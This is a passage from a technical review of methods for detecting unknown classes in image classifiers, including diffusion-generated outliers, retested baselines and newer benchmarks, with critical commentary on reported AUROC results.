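Removing the overlapping categories lowered DINO-DETR's score by one point more than removing the others did, and lowered Grounding DINO's by slightly less. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from reduced variety. However, this comparison controls only for the prompts, since Stable Diffusion itself was unchanged, and its training on similar objects could still have influenced what it generated.

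In this experiment, Stable Diffusion sometimes generated another car when prompted to replace a car with a penguin. Training on these images would have led the detector to classify some cars as unknown. Ilyas and colleagues used Grounding DINO to find such failures and restored the original image in each case. They found 1,307 regenerated cars, and correcting them raised average precision on cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

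### Dream-OOD: images from the edge of a class

Prompts only work for objects that somebody can name. Du and colleagues' method, Dream-OOD, instead looks for a point near a known class in the space of Stable Diffusion's word codes, and uses the point in place of a word:

1. Train an image encoder so that each photograph's feature vector points in the same direction as the code for its class name.
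2. Find the training images whose vectors are far from their neighbours, since these probably lie at the edge of their class.
3. Add random noise to these vectors several times, and keep the result that lies furthest from the training data.
4. Insert this vector into a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a …", where the code for the class name would normally go, and let Stable Diffusion generate the image.

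With little noise, the images still resemble the class, for example a jellyfish, and they resemble it less as the noise increases. Moderate noise worked best. Du and colleagues also tried interpolating between the codes of two class names, much as G-OpenMax mixes class codes, but the images usually still showed a known class.

The generated images train a binary output, "known" or "unknown", alongside the ordinary K-class softmax. This output starts from the energy score, which summarises all the logits in one number:

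$$S(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

A small network $\phi$ rescales the score $S$, and a logistic function turns the result into a probability. If $\phi$ left $S$ unchanged, the probability of "unknown" would be exactly what Neal and colleagues' K+1 classifier gives its extra class. But Dream-OOD trains the known-or-unknown decision separately, instead of putting "unknown" in one softmax with the known classes.

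In each experiment, Du and colleagues generated 1,000 images per known class, or 100,000 in total. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers, scenes and textures as the unknown, AUROC rose from 0.765 for the softmax threshold to 0.902. Accuracy on the known classes was 78.9%, compared with 79.0%. On the 100 ImageNet classes, AUROC rose only from 0.900 to 0.920, while ReAct, which adjusts an ordinary network's activations at test time and needs no generated images, reached 0.916. Dream-OOD's advantage over ReAct is no larger than the standard deviation between runs, 0.004.

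Du and colleagues also trained a detector for CIFAR-100 on 300,000 real outliers. They conclude that generated images can match or outperform real ones, but the result depends on the measure. Training on real outliers gave a slightly higher AUROC, 0.913 compared with 0.902 for Dream-OOD. But with a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the detector trained on real outliers also accepted 54% of unknown images, compared with 40% for Dream-OOD.

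Dream-OOD took 27 hours on the ImageNet classes, compared with 8 for an ordinary classifier. Generating the 100,000 images took about 10 of those hours, and the encoder and the final classifier took about 8 each. NPOS, an earlier method, draws vectors at the edge of the classes in a similar way but trains on them directly, without turning them into images. It took 8.4 hours and had an AUROC of 0.890, so here the conversion to images added 0.030 to the AUROC and more than tripled the training time.

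### Looking for a better boundary

Dream-OOD picks points where training data are sparse, which need not be near a boundary between classes. Liao and colleagues' *BOOD* instead pushes features across such a boundary. In an ablation on CIFAR-100, generating images from the features nearest the boundary without moving them gave an AUROC of 0.078, meaning the detector ranked 92% of pairs of known and unknown images in the wrong order. The generated images presumably showed ordinary members of the known classes, which the detector then learned to reject. Pushing randomly chosen features across the boundary gave an AUROC of 0.898, and pushing the nearest ones gave 0.974.

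Liao and colleagues report that the search for features takes only about 0.1 hours, while generating 100,000 images takes 7.5. The total is 16.7 hours, almost the same as they measured for Dream-OOD. The images take up 11.7 gigabytes. *BOOD* trains the same kind of binary output as Dream-OOD.

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, return to sparse regions but measure sparsity differently. Their method, SBOG, gives every point z an energy based on its distances d to all n known feature vectors:

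$$E(z)=-\varepsilon\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon}\Big)$$

The setting ε controls how quickly the influence of distant vectors fades. With ε set to 1 and two known vectors, a point at distances 1 and 3 from them has an energy of 1.57, and a point at distances 3 and 4 has an energy of 3.38. The formula comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, but with squared Euclidean distance it ranks points just as a standard density estimate would.

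SBOG starts from the known vectors with the highest energy and adds noise to them, as Dream-OOD does. It then discards any candidate that is no longer similar enough to the code for its class name, and keeps the remaining candidate with the highest energy. This similarity rule raised the share of top candidates that still belonged with their intended class from 38% to 82%.

This rule keeps the images from drifting into another known class or into nonsense, but an image that is unusual and still similar to "cat" may be an unusual cat. SBOG does not check that a generated image lies outside the class. Sun and Liu's comparison tables cover only detection, so they do not show whether the method reduces accuracy on known classes.

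The next table combines Sun and Liu's figures with Du and colleagues' softmax baseline. "Accepted" is the share of unknown images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of known ones. NCIS extends Dream-OOD. It replaces the added noise with a learned model of how the known data are distributed (*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, 2026). *GOOD* (2025) uses an ordinary classifier to steer the diffusion model while it generates each image.

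| Method | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, accepted | ImageNet-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | .765 | 80.2% | .900 | 48.1% |
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | .692 | 87.4% | .670 | 85.4% |
| Dream-OOD | .902 | 40.3% | .920 | 38.8% |
| NCIS | – | – | .933 | 33.9% |
| *BOOD* | .974 | 10.7% | .924 | 35.4% |
| *GOOD* | .933 | 25.7% | .963 | 17.7% |
| SBOG | .972 | 12.4% | .969 | 15.3% |

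The GAN did worse than the softmax threshold on both datasets, and Du and colleagues report that it cut accuracy on the ImageNet classes from 87.6% to 79.5%. Every diffusion method beat the threshold. SBOG was the most consistent, since BOOD was slightly better on CIFAR-100 but much worse on ImageNet. Sun and Liu copied the results for BOOD and GOOD from earlier papers because neither has official public code, so small differences between these methods may not mean much. The unknown images also come from other datasets rather than held-out classes.

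All of these methods inherit the limits of their generators. *GOOD* notes that relying on what a pretrained model has learned may restrict the variety of its samples. Liao and colleagues expect *BOOD* to perform worse when the known images look very different from the diffusion model's training data, which could rule out some medical or industrial uses.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use generated images to train something between a binary detector and a K+1 output. A language model that can read images lists the background elements of each photograph, such as bamboo and a railing behind a panda. A diffusion model then gradually replaces the panda with these elements, guided by the energy score of an ordinary classifier. The results help to fine-tune CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space.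 CLIP compares each test image with the names of the known classes, $\mathcal Y$, and with a long list of other names, $\mathcal Y^-$:

$$S(x)=\frac{\text{sim}(x,\mathcal Y)}{\text{sim}(x,\mathcal Y)+\text{sim}(x,\mathcal Y^-)}$$

A low score marks the image as unknown. In effect, "unknown" consists of many named classes instead of one. Li and colleagues report a gain of 2.8 percentage points in AUROC over existing methods with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data. The overlap problem is even greater here, because the list of other names may include the test classes.

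### DiffGRE: new categories from old attributes

A detector only has to reject unknown inputs, but a category discovery system must also sort them into new categories, for example by separating two bird species that were both missing from the training data. In *Generate, Refine, and Encode*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2025) generate training images for a version of this task in which the system must label test images one at a time. Their method, DiffGRE, combines two photographs from different known categories in the hope that their attributes will form a plausible new category.

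DiffGRE encodes each photograph in three ways: as a Stable Diffusion code, as CLIP image features, and as CLIP text features of an automatic caption. It then mixes each pair of codes:

$$\bar z=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1+\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2$$

Here θ is the angle between the two codes. If they are at right angles and λ is 0.5, each gets a weight of 0.71, which keeps the mixed code the same length as the originals, whereas a plain average would make it 29% shorter. Stable Diffusion turns the mixed codes into images, and DiffGRE discards those that are too similar, on average, to the known categories.

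For CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species of which 100 are known, Liu and colleagues generated about 5,000 images in 12 hours and kept 1,200. The additional images and training steps increased training time from 16 minutes to almost two and a half hours.

DiffGRE clusters the kept images together with the labelled images instead of putting the kept images in a class K+1. It uses the clusters as categories to train both the features and an additional classifier. On CUB it found 116 categories, only 16 more than the number of known ones.

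Liu and colleagues compared DiffGRE's images with those from other sources, keeping the other steps the same. One of these sources, Diff-Mix, turns an image of one category into an image of another category that the user names. The table gives accuracy on CUB in percent.

| Source of generated images | Known categories | Unknown categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline method) | 50.9 | 22.9 |
| Mixing pixels | 55.6 | 22.1 |
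| Diff-Mix, names of known categories | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| Diff-Mix, names of unknown categories | 56.6 | 24.3 |
| DiffGRE | 58.2 | 23.8 |

Given the names of known categories, Diff-Mix improved accuracy on known birds by 3.5 percentage points but slightly reduced it on unknown ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing known classes in this way produces only more known classes. DiffGRE, which was designed to supply unknown categories, does better, but it also helps mainly with known ones, improving accuracy by 7.3 points on known categories and 0.9 on unknown ones. Across all six datasets tested, it raised accuracy from 49.1% to 56.7% on known categories but only from 24.3% to 25.9% on unknown ones.

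Diff-Mix did best on unknown birds when it was given their names, which the task's rules forbid. This result supports the overlap objection, since it suggests that the generator can produce useful images of the test species from their names. But Diff-Mix fine-tunes the diffusion model first, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

Liu and colleagues also show a bird generated from two images of albatrosses whose closest match among the real photographs was a groove-billed ani, an unknown category. They take this as a sign that attributes of known birds can combine into an unknown one. But Stable Diffusion may have learned what anis look like from the web. About half of CUB's photographs show unknown categories, so a random image would also match one about half the time.

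To find out how much better real data would be, Liu and colleagues replaced the generated images with the unlabelled test images. They measured accuracy by clustering the features into the correct number of categories. The table shows the accuracy for unknown categories, in percent.

| Additional training images | CUB | Molluscs |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline method) | 51.6 | 27.1 |
| DiffGRE | 54.7 | 30.8 |
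| Real test images | 60.4 | 36.7 |

Their figures do not support their conclusion that generated images contribute almost as much as real ones on unknown categories. Generated images added 3.1 points on CUB and 3.7 on molluscs, a little over a third of the 8.8 and 9.6 points that real images added. However, the real images were the test images themselves, so their gains are an upper limit, and real photographs of other species would probably help less.

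### A radar GAN with physical parameters

Some kinds of data have no large pretrained generator. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, want to recognise drones from the 5G phone signals that the drones reflect. Spinning blades shift the frequency of the reflection, and a spectrogram shows how this shift changes over time. Physics can supply some of the information that the training data lack in this case.

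With an ordinary conditional GAN, a user can request only the drones in the training data. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan's GAN receives a list of measurements instead of a class label, including the number of rotors, the number of blades on each, their length and their speed. A user can therefore describe a drone that the GAN was never trained on. Two additional losses penalise the generator when a spectrogram does not match its description. They compare its maximum frequency shift and its blade-pass frequency, the rate at which blades go by, with the values from physics:

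$$f_{\max}=\frac{2\,(2\pi\ell f_{\text{rot}})}{\lambda}\cos\frac{\beta}{2},\qquad f_{\text{bp}}=N_b f_{\text{rot}}$$

Here ℓ is the blade length, $f_{\text{rot}}$ the number of rotations per second, λ the radio wavelength, β the angle between transmitter and receiver as seen from the drone, and $N_b$ the number of blades per rotor. With β at 0, a racing drone with two 6.5-centimetre blades per rotor at 220 rotations per second should have a blade-pass frequency of 440 hertz and a maximum shift of about 2,090 hertz. For a large six-rotor drone with 19-centimetre blades at 55 rotations per second, the values are 110 hertz and about 1,530 hertz. Neither formula contains the number of rotors, so the additional losses do not help make a six-rotor drone look different from a four-rotor one.

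The GAN generates about 100,000 spectrograms from across the range of possible drones. The classifier pretrains on these, then trains on about 300 examples of each known class. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the features of the known classes, and a clustering algorithm sorts whatever falls outside it. The generated spectrograms only shape the features, and the method has neither an output for "unknown" nor a binary detector trained on generated samples.

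The overlap objection applies here too, because the pretraining range of one to six rotors and 50 to 300 rotations per second includes the exact specifications of the racing drone and the six-rotor drone that Kulhandjian and Aslanyan hold out as unknown. They chose the range by hand, so they could have left a gap around these two drones and tested whether the benefit remained.

The next table gives their results with these two drones as the unknown classes. Each kind of augmentation added 1,000 spectrograms per class. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the true drone types, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

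| Additional training data | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | .452 | .970 |
| Noise and shifts | 91.0% | .508 | .975 |
| Ordinary conditional GAN | 78.0% | .455 | .007 |
| GAN with physical parameters | 91.1% | .557 | .965 |

Conditioning on physical parameters clearly prevents the damage that the ordinary GAN does. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan attribute that damage to spectrograms that don't match their labels, such as one with the wrong blade-pass frequency for the drone it is labelled as. The table contradicts their claim that physics-conditioned generation is the key to open-set recognition, because the unknown drones clustered just as well with no generated data, and simple noise and shifts gave the same accuracy.

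Detection of unknown drones was close to guessing or worse in every case. In a second experiment with the same two unknown drones, the ranking reversed, with an AUROC of 0.630 for the ordinary GAN and 0.489 for the physical one. With only the racing drone unknown, the physical GAN scored 0.245, so it usually ranked the unknown drone as more familiar than the known ones. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan attribute the lower scores to a tighter boundary around the known classes and consider clustering the more important measure. However, tightening the boundary by moving a threshold would not change the AUROC, and a system that cannot separate unknown drones from known ones will mix the two in the samples it clusters.

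Clustering also became harder with three unknown classes, and the index for the physical GAN fell from 0.921 to 0.544. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan attribute this to overlapping blade-pass frequencies, but the overlap they cite is between the new unknown class, a fixed-wing aircraft, and a drone from the known classes. The three unknown classes' frequencies don't overlap with one another. All the test signals came from a simulator built on the same physics as the additional losses, so the tests should favour the physical GAN over the ordinary one.

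## Retesting the methods against a well-trained ordinary classifier

Most papers on generated samples measure their gains against an ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold, and many take that classifier's scores from Neal and colleagues' 2018 experiments. Vaze and colleagues trained the ordinary classifier properly and found that it could compete with the best methods of the time. They conclude that they have too little evidence to reject the idea in their paper's subtitle, that a good closed-set classifier is all you need.

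### A baseline trained for 30 epochs

Neal and colleagues trained all their models for only 30 epochs, according to their public code. The short training applied to both OSRCI and the softmax threshold, so their own comparison was fair in this respect. Later authors made the comparison unfair by training their own methods for longer while copying the old baseline results. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained for 100 epochs. When Vaze and colleagues also trained the ordinary classifier for 100 epochs on TinyImageNet, its AUROC was 0.689, compared with the copied 0.577.

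They then improved the training step by step, using standard techniques from image classification. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell smoothly instead of in sudden drops. RandAugment distorted the training images at random to add variety. In the final version, the learning rate rose gradually from zero to its peak over the first 20 epochs (warm-up) and jumped back to that peak at epochs 200 and 400. The table shows the main steps on TinyImageNet. All rows after the first use the maximum logit score.

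| Training | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, maximum softmax score | 64.3% | .689 |
| The same classifier, maximum logit score | 64.3% | .696 |
| 200 epochs, smooth learning rate | 77.7% | .748 |
| With RandAugment | 79.8% | .766 |
| 600 epochs, two restarts | 82.5% | .782 |
| With warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | .830 |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | .840 |

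Vaze and colleagues set aside a fifth of the known training images and chose the RandAugment and label smoothing settings that gave the highest accuracy on that fifth. They used no unknown images to choose these settings.

Adding label smoothing raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, but it raised AUROC by 0.048, almost as much as the switch to 200 epochs, which raised accuracy by 13.4 points. The smoothing was very strong, at 0.9. With 20 classes, the usual formula then gives a target of 14.5% for the correct class and 4.5% for each of the others. Softened labels can evidently improve detection without any generated samples, which adds to the doubt about DIAS, whose hard samples also carry softened labels.

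### The link between accuracy and detection

Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at open-set recognition. They trained a softmax classifier, ARPL and ARPL+CS on the standard tests and found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC. One might expect the opposite, because a more accurate classifier is fitted more closely to the known classes.

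Much of this correlation probably reflects differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to reject, while TinyImageNet is hard on both tasks. The two scores would therefore rise together across datasets even if improving a classifier did nothing for detection. The steps in the table above, which had a correlation of 0.93, are better evidence because the dataset stays the same.

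On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues compared networks of several designs, all classifying the same 1,000 known classes. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and detection of unknown ones was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99 in both cases. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but it had been pretrained on some of the "unknown" classes.

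The first of their two explanations is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if the predictions it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. With unlimited data, minimising the usual classification loss produces a calibrated classifier, so a more accurate one should also be better at indicating when its predictions are uncertain. But calibration concerns only images from known classes. A perfectly calibrated classifier of cats, dogs and horses could still give every truck a 99% probability of being a cat.

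### Why the maximum logit works better than softmax

The second explanation concerns the length of the feature vector. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector and $w_j$ the weight vector of class $j$, the logit for that class is $w_j\cdot f(x)$, and the loss for an image of class $c$ is

$$\mathcal L=-w_c\cdot f(x)+\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{w_j\cdot f(x)}$$

A longer feature vector widens the gaps between the logits, which lowers the loss when the network classifies an image correctly. When the network is unsure or wrong, a longer vector raises the loss by enlarging the logits of the wrong classes. Training therefore lengthens the vectors of easy images more than those of difficult ones. Vaze and colleagues measured vector lengths during training on CIFAR-10. Known and unknown images started with vectors of similar length, but those of known images grew much more. The network seems to give unfamiliar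 objects short vectors, as it does difficult images.

Each logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the class weight vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Softmax uses only the gaps between logits, so it can score an unknown image as more familiar than a known one. Suppose the weight vectors of "cat", "dog" and "horse" have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart. A real cat has a feature vector of length 10 that points 30 degrees away from "cat" and towards "dog", so its logits are 8.7, 0 and −8.7. An unknown animal has a feature vector of length 7 that points exactly at "cat", so its logits are 7, −3.5 and −3.5. Softmax gives the real cat a top probability of 99.98% and the unknown animal 99.99%, while the maximum logit ranks them correctly, at 8.7 and 7.

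In the first two rows of the TinyImageNet table, switching from softmax to logit scores raised AUROC slightly but lowered OSCR from 0.514 to 0.507. OSCR also depends on whether known images are labeled correctly, and softmax is probably better at giving low scores to the known images that the classifier gets wrong.

### OSRCI and ARPL+CS with better training

Vaze and colleagues also retrained two methods that use generated images, with the same small nine-layer network. The table gives the AUROC for each.

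| Test | OSRCI, retrained | ARPL+CS, retrained | Ordinary classifier, softmax score | Ordinary classifier, logit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .985 | .992 | .986 | .993 |
| SVHN | .899 | .968 | .960 | .971 |
| CIFAR-10 | .872 | .939 | .901 | .936 |
| CIFAR+10 | .911 | .981 | .956 | .979 |
| CIFAR+50 | .903 | .967 | .940 | .965 |
| TinyImageNet | .626 | .825 | .827 | .830 |

OSRCI beat the softmax threshold on all six tests in 2018 but lost to it on all six in the retest. Better training raised OSRCI's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.699 to 0.872 and the ordinary classifier's from 0.677 to 0.901. On TinyImageNet, OSRCI improved by 0.040 and the ordinary classifier by 0.250. Most of the ordinary classifier's improvement came from training, since the logit score added 0.035 on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on TinyImageNet.

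ARPL+CS and the logit score are practically tied. Their averages differ by 0.0003, and their scores differ by no more than 0.005 on any single test. In an earlier run on CIFAR-10, each method's AUROC varied by more than 0.01 between splits.

These results show that the old baseline was far too weak, but they are less conclusive about generated samples. Vaze and colleagues improved only the last stage of OSRCI, the training of the K+1 classifier, and kept its old GAN, which might produce more useful images with modern training. Their table also has no retrained ARPL without confusing samples, so it does not isolate their contribution. The comparison covers only two generators, OSRCI's outdated one and ARPL's, because Vaze and colleagues left out OpenGAN for using real outliers to choose a model and PROSER for having lower published scores than ARPL.

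### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Another weakness of the standard tests is that they do not define what counts as a new class. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle is unknown if the classifier's job is to tell breeds apart, but known if its job is to tell dogs from cats, and the training data do not show which job is intended. In CIFAR+10, the known classes might be aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and the unknown ones might include bees and porcupines. A classifier could reject a bee because it recognises that the object is new, or merely because photographs of insects have different colours and backgrounds.

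Their Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) is meant to test only the recognition of new classes. In three of its four parts, all classes are variants of one thing: bird species, car models or aircraft. People have marked 312 attributes in the bird collection, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues describe each species by how often it shows each attribute, then measure how similar each unknown species is to the known species it most resembles. The most similar unknown species form the hard set. The hard set for cars includes vehicles with the same make, model and body type as a known class but from a different year.

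The fourth part uses ImageNet, whose classes form a tree, with "elephant" below "mammal", for example. An unknown class is easy if its total distance in the tree from the 1,000 known classes is large, and hard if it is small. AUROC was 0.05 to 0.06 lower on the hard set than on the easy one. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006.

On SSB, the ordinary classifier with the logit score again did about as well as ARPL or better. For birds, it scored 0.883 on the easy set and 0.793 on the hard one, compared with 0.835 and 0.755 for ARPL. On ImageNet, ARPL was slightly ahead, at 0.793 and 0.740 compared with 0.787 and 0.728. These figures are for ARPL without generated samples, because the version with them, ARPL+CS, needed too much memory. In an attempt on the smaller collections, ARPL+CS scored slightly below plain ARPL.

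Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, explain why a change of style should not count as a new class. A driving system trained in daylight should flag a bicycle if it has never seen one, but it should ideally still recognise cars at night, when they look quite different. They tested an ImageNet classifier with the logit score on both kinds of change. The score was better at detecting drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of *known* classes (AUROC 0.867) than new classes from SSB's hard set (0.751).

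Random noise can also be harder to detect than unfamiliar photographs. When Vaze and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, its logit score separated known images from random noise with an AUROC of 0.735 and from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.777. ARPL+CS scored lower on both, at 0.676 and 0.730. A method's success with one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

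### Later results on the small tests

The logit score is still a strong baseline on the original tests. In a table in *SphOR* (2025), it scores 0.936 on CIFAR-10 and 0.830 on TinyImageNet. That paper's own method, which changes how the network represents classes, scores only about 0.01 higher on each test, at 0.945 and 0.841. The table also has a second row labelled as the maximum logit score, with 0.677 and 0.577, but these are the 2018 softmax figures from the undertrained baseline.

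Some results favour generated samples. Wang and colleagues compared ARPL+CS with an ordinary classifier, using an 18-layer network and the logit score for both. ARPL+CS averaged 0.923 over CIFAR-10, CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 and TinyImageNet, while the ordinary classifier averaged 0.903. However, the ordinary classifier in the 2022 retest averaged 0.928 on the same four tests, even with a smaller network. It was trained for 600 epochs, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs for 200 on the CIFAR-10 tests. The advantage of ARPL+CS may again come from a baseline that could have been stronger.

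*OpenAUC* makes a more careful comparison between an ordinary classifier with the improved training and one that also learns from mixed features. The second classifier's loss penalises it for ranking a mixture as more familiar than a known image. The full version applies this penalty only to known images that the classifier already labels correctly, while the simple version applies it to all known images. The table gives the scores, in percent, on the paper's own metric, which requires both a correct label and a correct ranking.

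| Test | Ordinary classifier | Mixed features, simple loss | Mixed features, full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| SVHN | 93.9 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR+10 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR+50 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 74.3 | 74.0 | 75.9 |

With the full loss, mixed features improve on the ordinary classifier in all six tests. This is probably the best evidence that generated samples can improve a well-trained classifier on the small tests. But the gains depend heavily on the loss. With the simple version, the same kind of samples made results slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The full loss was also designed to maximise the metric that the table reports.

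High accuracy helps a classifier reject unknown inputs, but other experiments show that accuracy and detection don't always improve together. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the average AUROC of the logit score against six other datasets fell from 0.944 to 0.866. ARPL+CS had an AUROC of 0.951 with an accuracy of only 91.0%. *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning* (2025) varies the temperature during training. This setting controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and dissimilar images. The paper reports better detection on the small tests with about the same accuracy, and improvements in both on SSB.

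### Tests with large pretrained networks

The 2022 study used small networks for its central comparison, and much larger ones are now available. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these larger networks on unknown-class images found in ImageNet itself. An earlier project had checked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators re-examined these and identified 655 as objects from outside those classes. One is a Denison barb, a small striped fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

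These images are an unusually strict test because the people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled them. They also came from the same collection process as the known images, so differences in style give a detector little help. The table gives results for five of the eight networks. Its last column shows each network's result with the best of 21 scoring rules, which is generous because the best rule was chosen using the test images.

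| Network | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, logit score | AUROC, best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 84.9% | .718 | .718 | .742 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | .755 | .786 | .814 |
| DINOv3-7B | 90.1% | .753 | .794 | .810 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3% | .735 | .715 | .831 |
| EVA02-L | 91.5% | .744 | .720 | .842 |

The most accurate network barely outperforms the least accurate one when both use the logit score. Across all eight networks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is only about 0.15 with the logit score, but about 0.9 with the best score for each network. More accurate networks therefore still tend to be better at detection in this test, but the maximum logit no longer shows this reliably. It had a lower AUROC than the softmax score on four of the eight networks.

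Most of the best-performing scores belong to the Mahalanobis family. They measure how far an image's features lie from the average features of each known class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. Like the logit score, they need no generated samples. But every combination of network and score still accepted at least 64.4% of the unknown images at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones.

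Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested the networks on older benchmarks, including SSB's ImageNet sets, and their results show two problems with those sets. The first is that many large networks have already trained on the unknown classes. These classes come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which five of the eight networks trained before learning the 1,000 known classes. On the hard set, these five reached AUROCs of 0.859 to 0.927 with their best scores, while the other three reached 0.783 to 0.855. The networks differ in other ways too, but earlier training on the unknown classes would be expected to help.

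The second problem is that many of the "unknown" images contain known objects. Another team had drawn 400 images from each set and removed every image showing an object from one of the 1,000 known classes, which left only 151 easy and 208 hard images. EVA02-L's best AUROC was 0.986 on the cleaned easy images, compared with 0.921 on the full easy set. Some of the apparent errors on SSB are therefore correct recognitions of known objects.

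Large pretrained networks are also not available for every kind of data, so training a better classifier is not always an option. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) trains a classifier on brain-wave recordings of three types of epileptic seizure and tests it on types it has not seen. Its accuracy on the known types was between 55% and 74%, depending on which type was left out. The energy score, which like the maximum logit depends on the overall level of the logits, had an AUROC of 0.642, compared with 0.551 for softmax. According to the paper, a classifier of this quality limits how well any score computed from its outputs can work.

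### The strongest recent case for generated samples

*Known Meets Unknown* observes that most recent methods avoid generated samples because the samples may not represent real unknown data. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that generated images are often low quality and less effective on complex datasets, though some newer methods use Stable Diffusion.

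Real outliers have not solved the problem either. Wang and colleagues found that uniform-target training on real outliers gave the best results on most small tests but did badly on larger ones. With photographs of places as outliers, it lowered AUROC on SSB's easy birds from 0.883 to 0.792. On ImageNet's easy set, it raised AUROC from 0.803 to 0.824. The outliers helped more when they were closer to the test images in feature space, and suitable ones are hard to find for large, varied datasets. A generator could in principle supply samples where no suitable real images exist.

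Diffusion models have produced the highest scores of this kind. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known data, *GOOD* reached an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.900 for a softmax threshold, a gap too large to be noise. But the unknown images came from other datasets, and comparable images are no longer difficult for strong networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that EVA02-L, with the best scoring function for each dataset and no generated samples, reached 0.998 on plants, 0.946 on scenes and 0.941 on textures, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data. EVA02-L is a far larger network with far more pretraining, so these figures do not show that *GOOD* is unnecessary, but they suggest that its advantage should be tested on stronger networks and on unknown classes closer to the known ones.

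The most promising recent result on such classes comes from generating names instead of images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, including versions of CLIP. Like Li and colleagues, they added other names to those of the known classes. A language model, GPT-5.4, supplied the names of about 20 close relatives of each known class, such as related species or near-identical instruments. For comparison, they used 5,000 words from WordNet, a lexical database, chosen to be as unlike the known classes as possible. The table gives the average share of unknown images that the eight models accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known images.

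| Added names | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven simple scores) | 77.8% |
| Distant words from WordNet | 74.6% |
| Close relatives from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% |
| Both | 58.8% |
| True names of the unknown objects | 13.8% |

The close relatives helped every model, and no model needed retraining. With them, the best model accepted 51.3% of the unknown images, fewer than any ordinary classifier did with any of the 21 scores. However, the generated names may match the test labels better than they would match truly new objects, because GPT-5.4 also described the test images for the annotators, who made the final decisions.

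The last row of the table requires knowing the unknown classes in advance, so it is not a usable method. It does show that the models can already tell these images apart if they have the right names for comparison. The hard part is guessing which unknown things will turn up. Close relatives work best for the 655 look-alikes, but on thirteen other datasets the models accepted an average of 58.3% of unknown images with close relatives and 47.2% with distant words. On photographs of plants, the rates were 40.4% and 1.2%. The same trade-off appeared between PROSER's mixtures and AOSR's random points.

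## What the methods add to training and to the deployed model

A well-trained ordinary classifier does about as well as several of these methods on the standard tests, so it matters how much the methods add to training and to the deployed model. They add mostly to training. Generators, encoders and critics are usually not needed afterwards, and the remaining classifier is hardly larger than an ordinary one.

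The table compares the main methods with an ordinary classifier that uses the maximum logit score. Several methods start from an ordinary classifier, and the count of networks includes it.

| Method | Networks trained | Training stages | Real outliers | Change to the output layer | Extra work per test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit score | 1 | Ordinary training | No | None | None |
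| G-OpenMax | 4: two classifiers, generator, discriminator | Classifier, GAN, selection of images, second classifier, Weibull fit | No | One more output, then Weibull correction | Distances to class means |
| OSRCI | 5: two classifiers, encoder, generator, critic | Classifier and GAN, search, second classifier | No | A constant logit of 0 | One subtraction |
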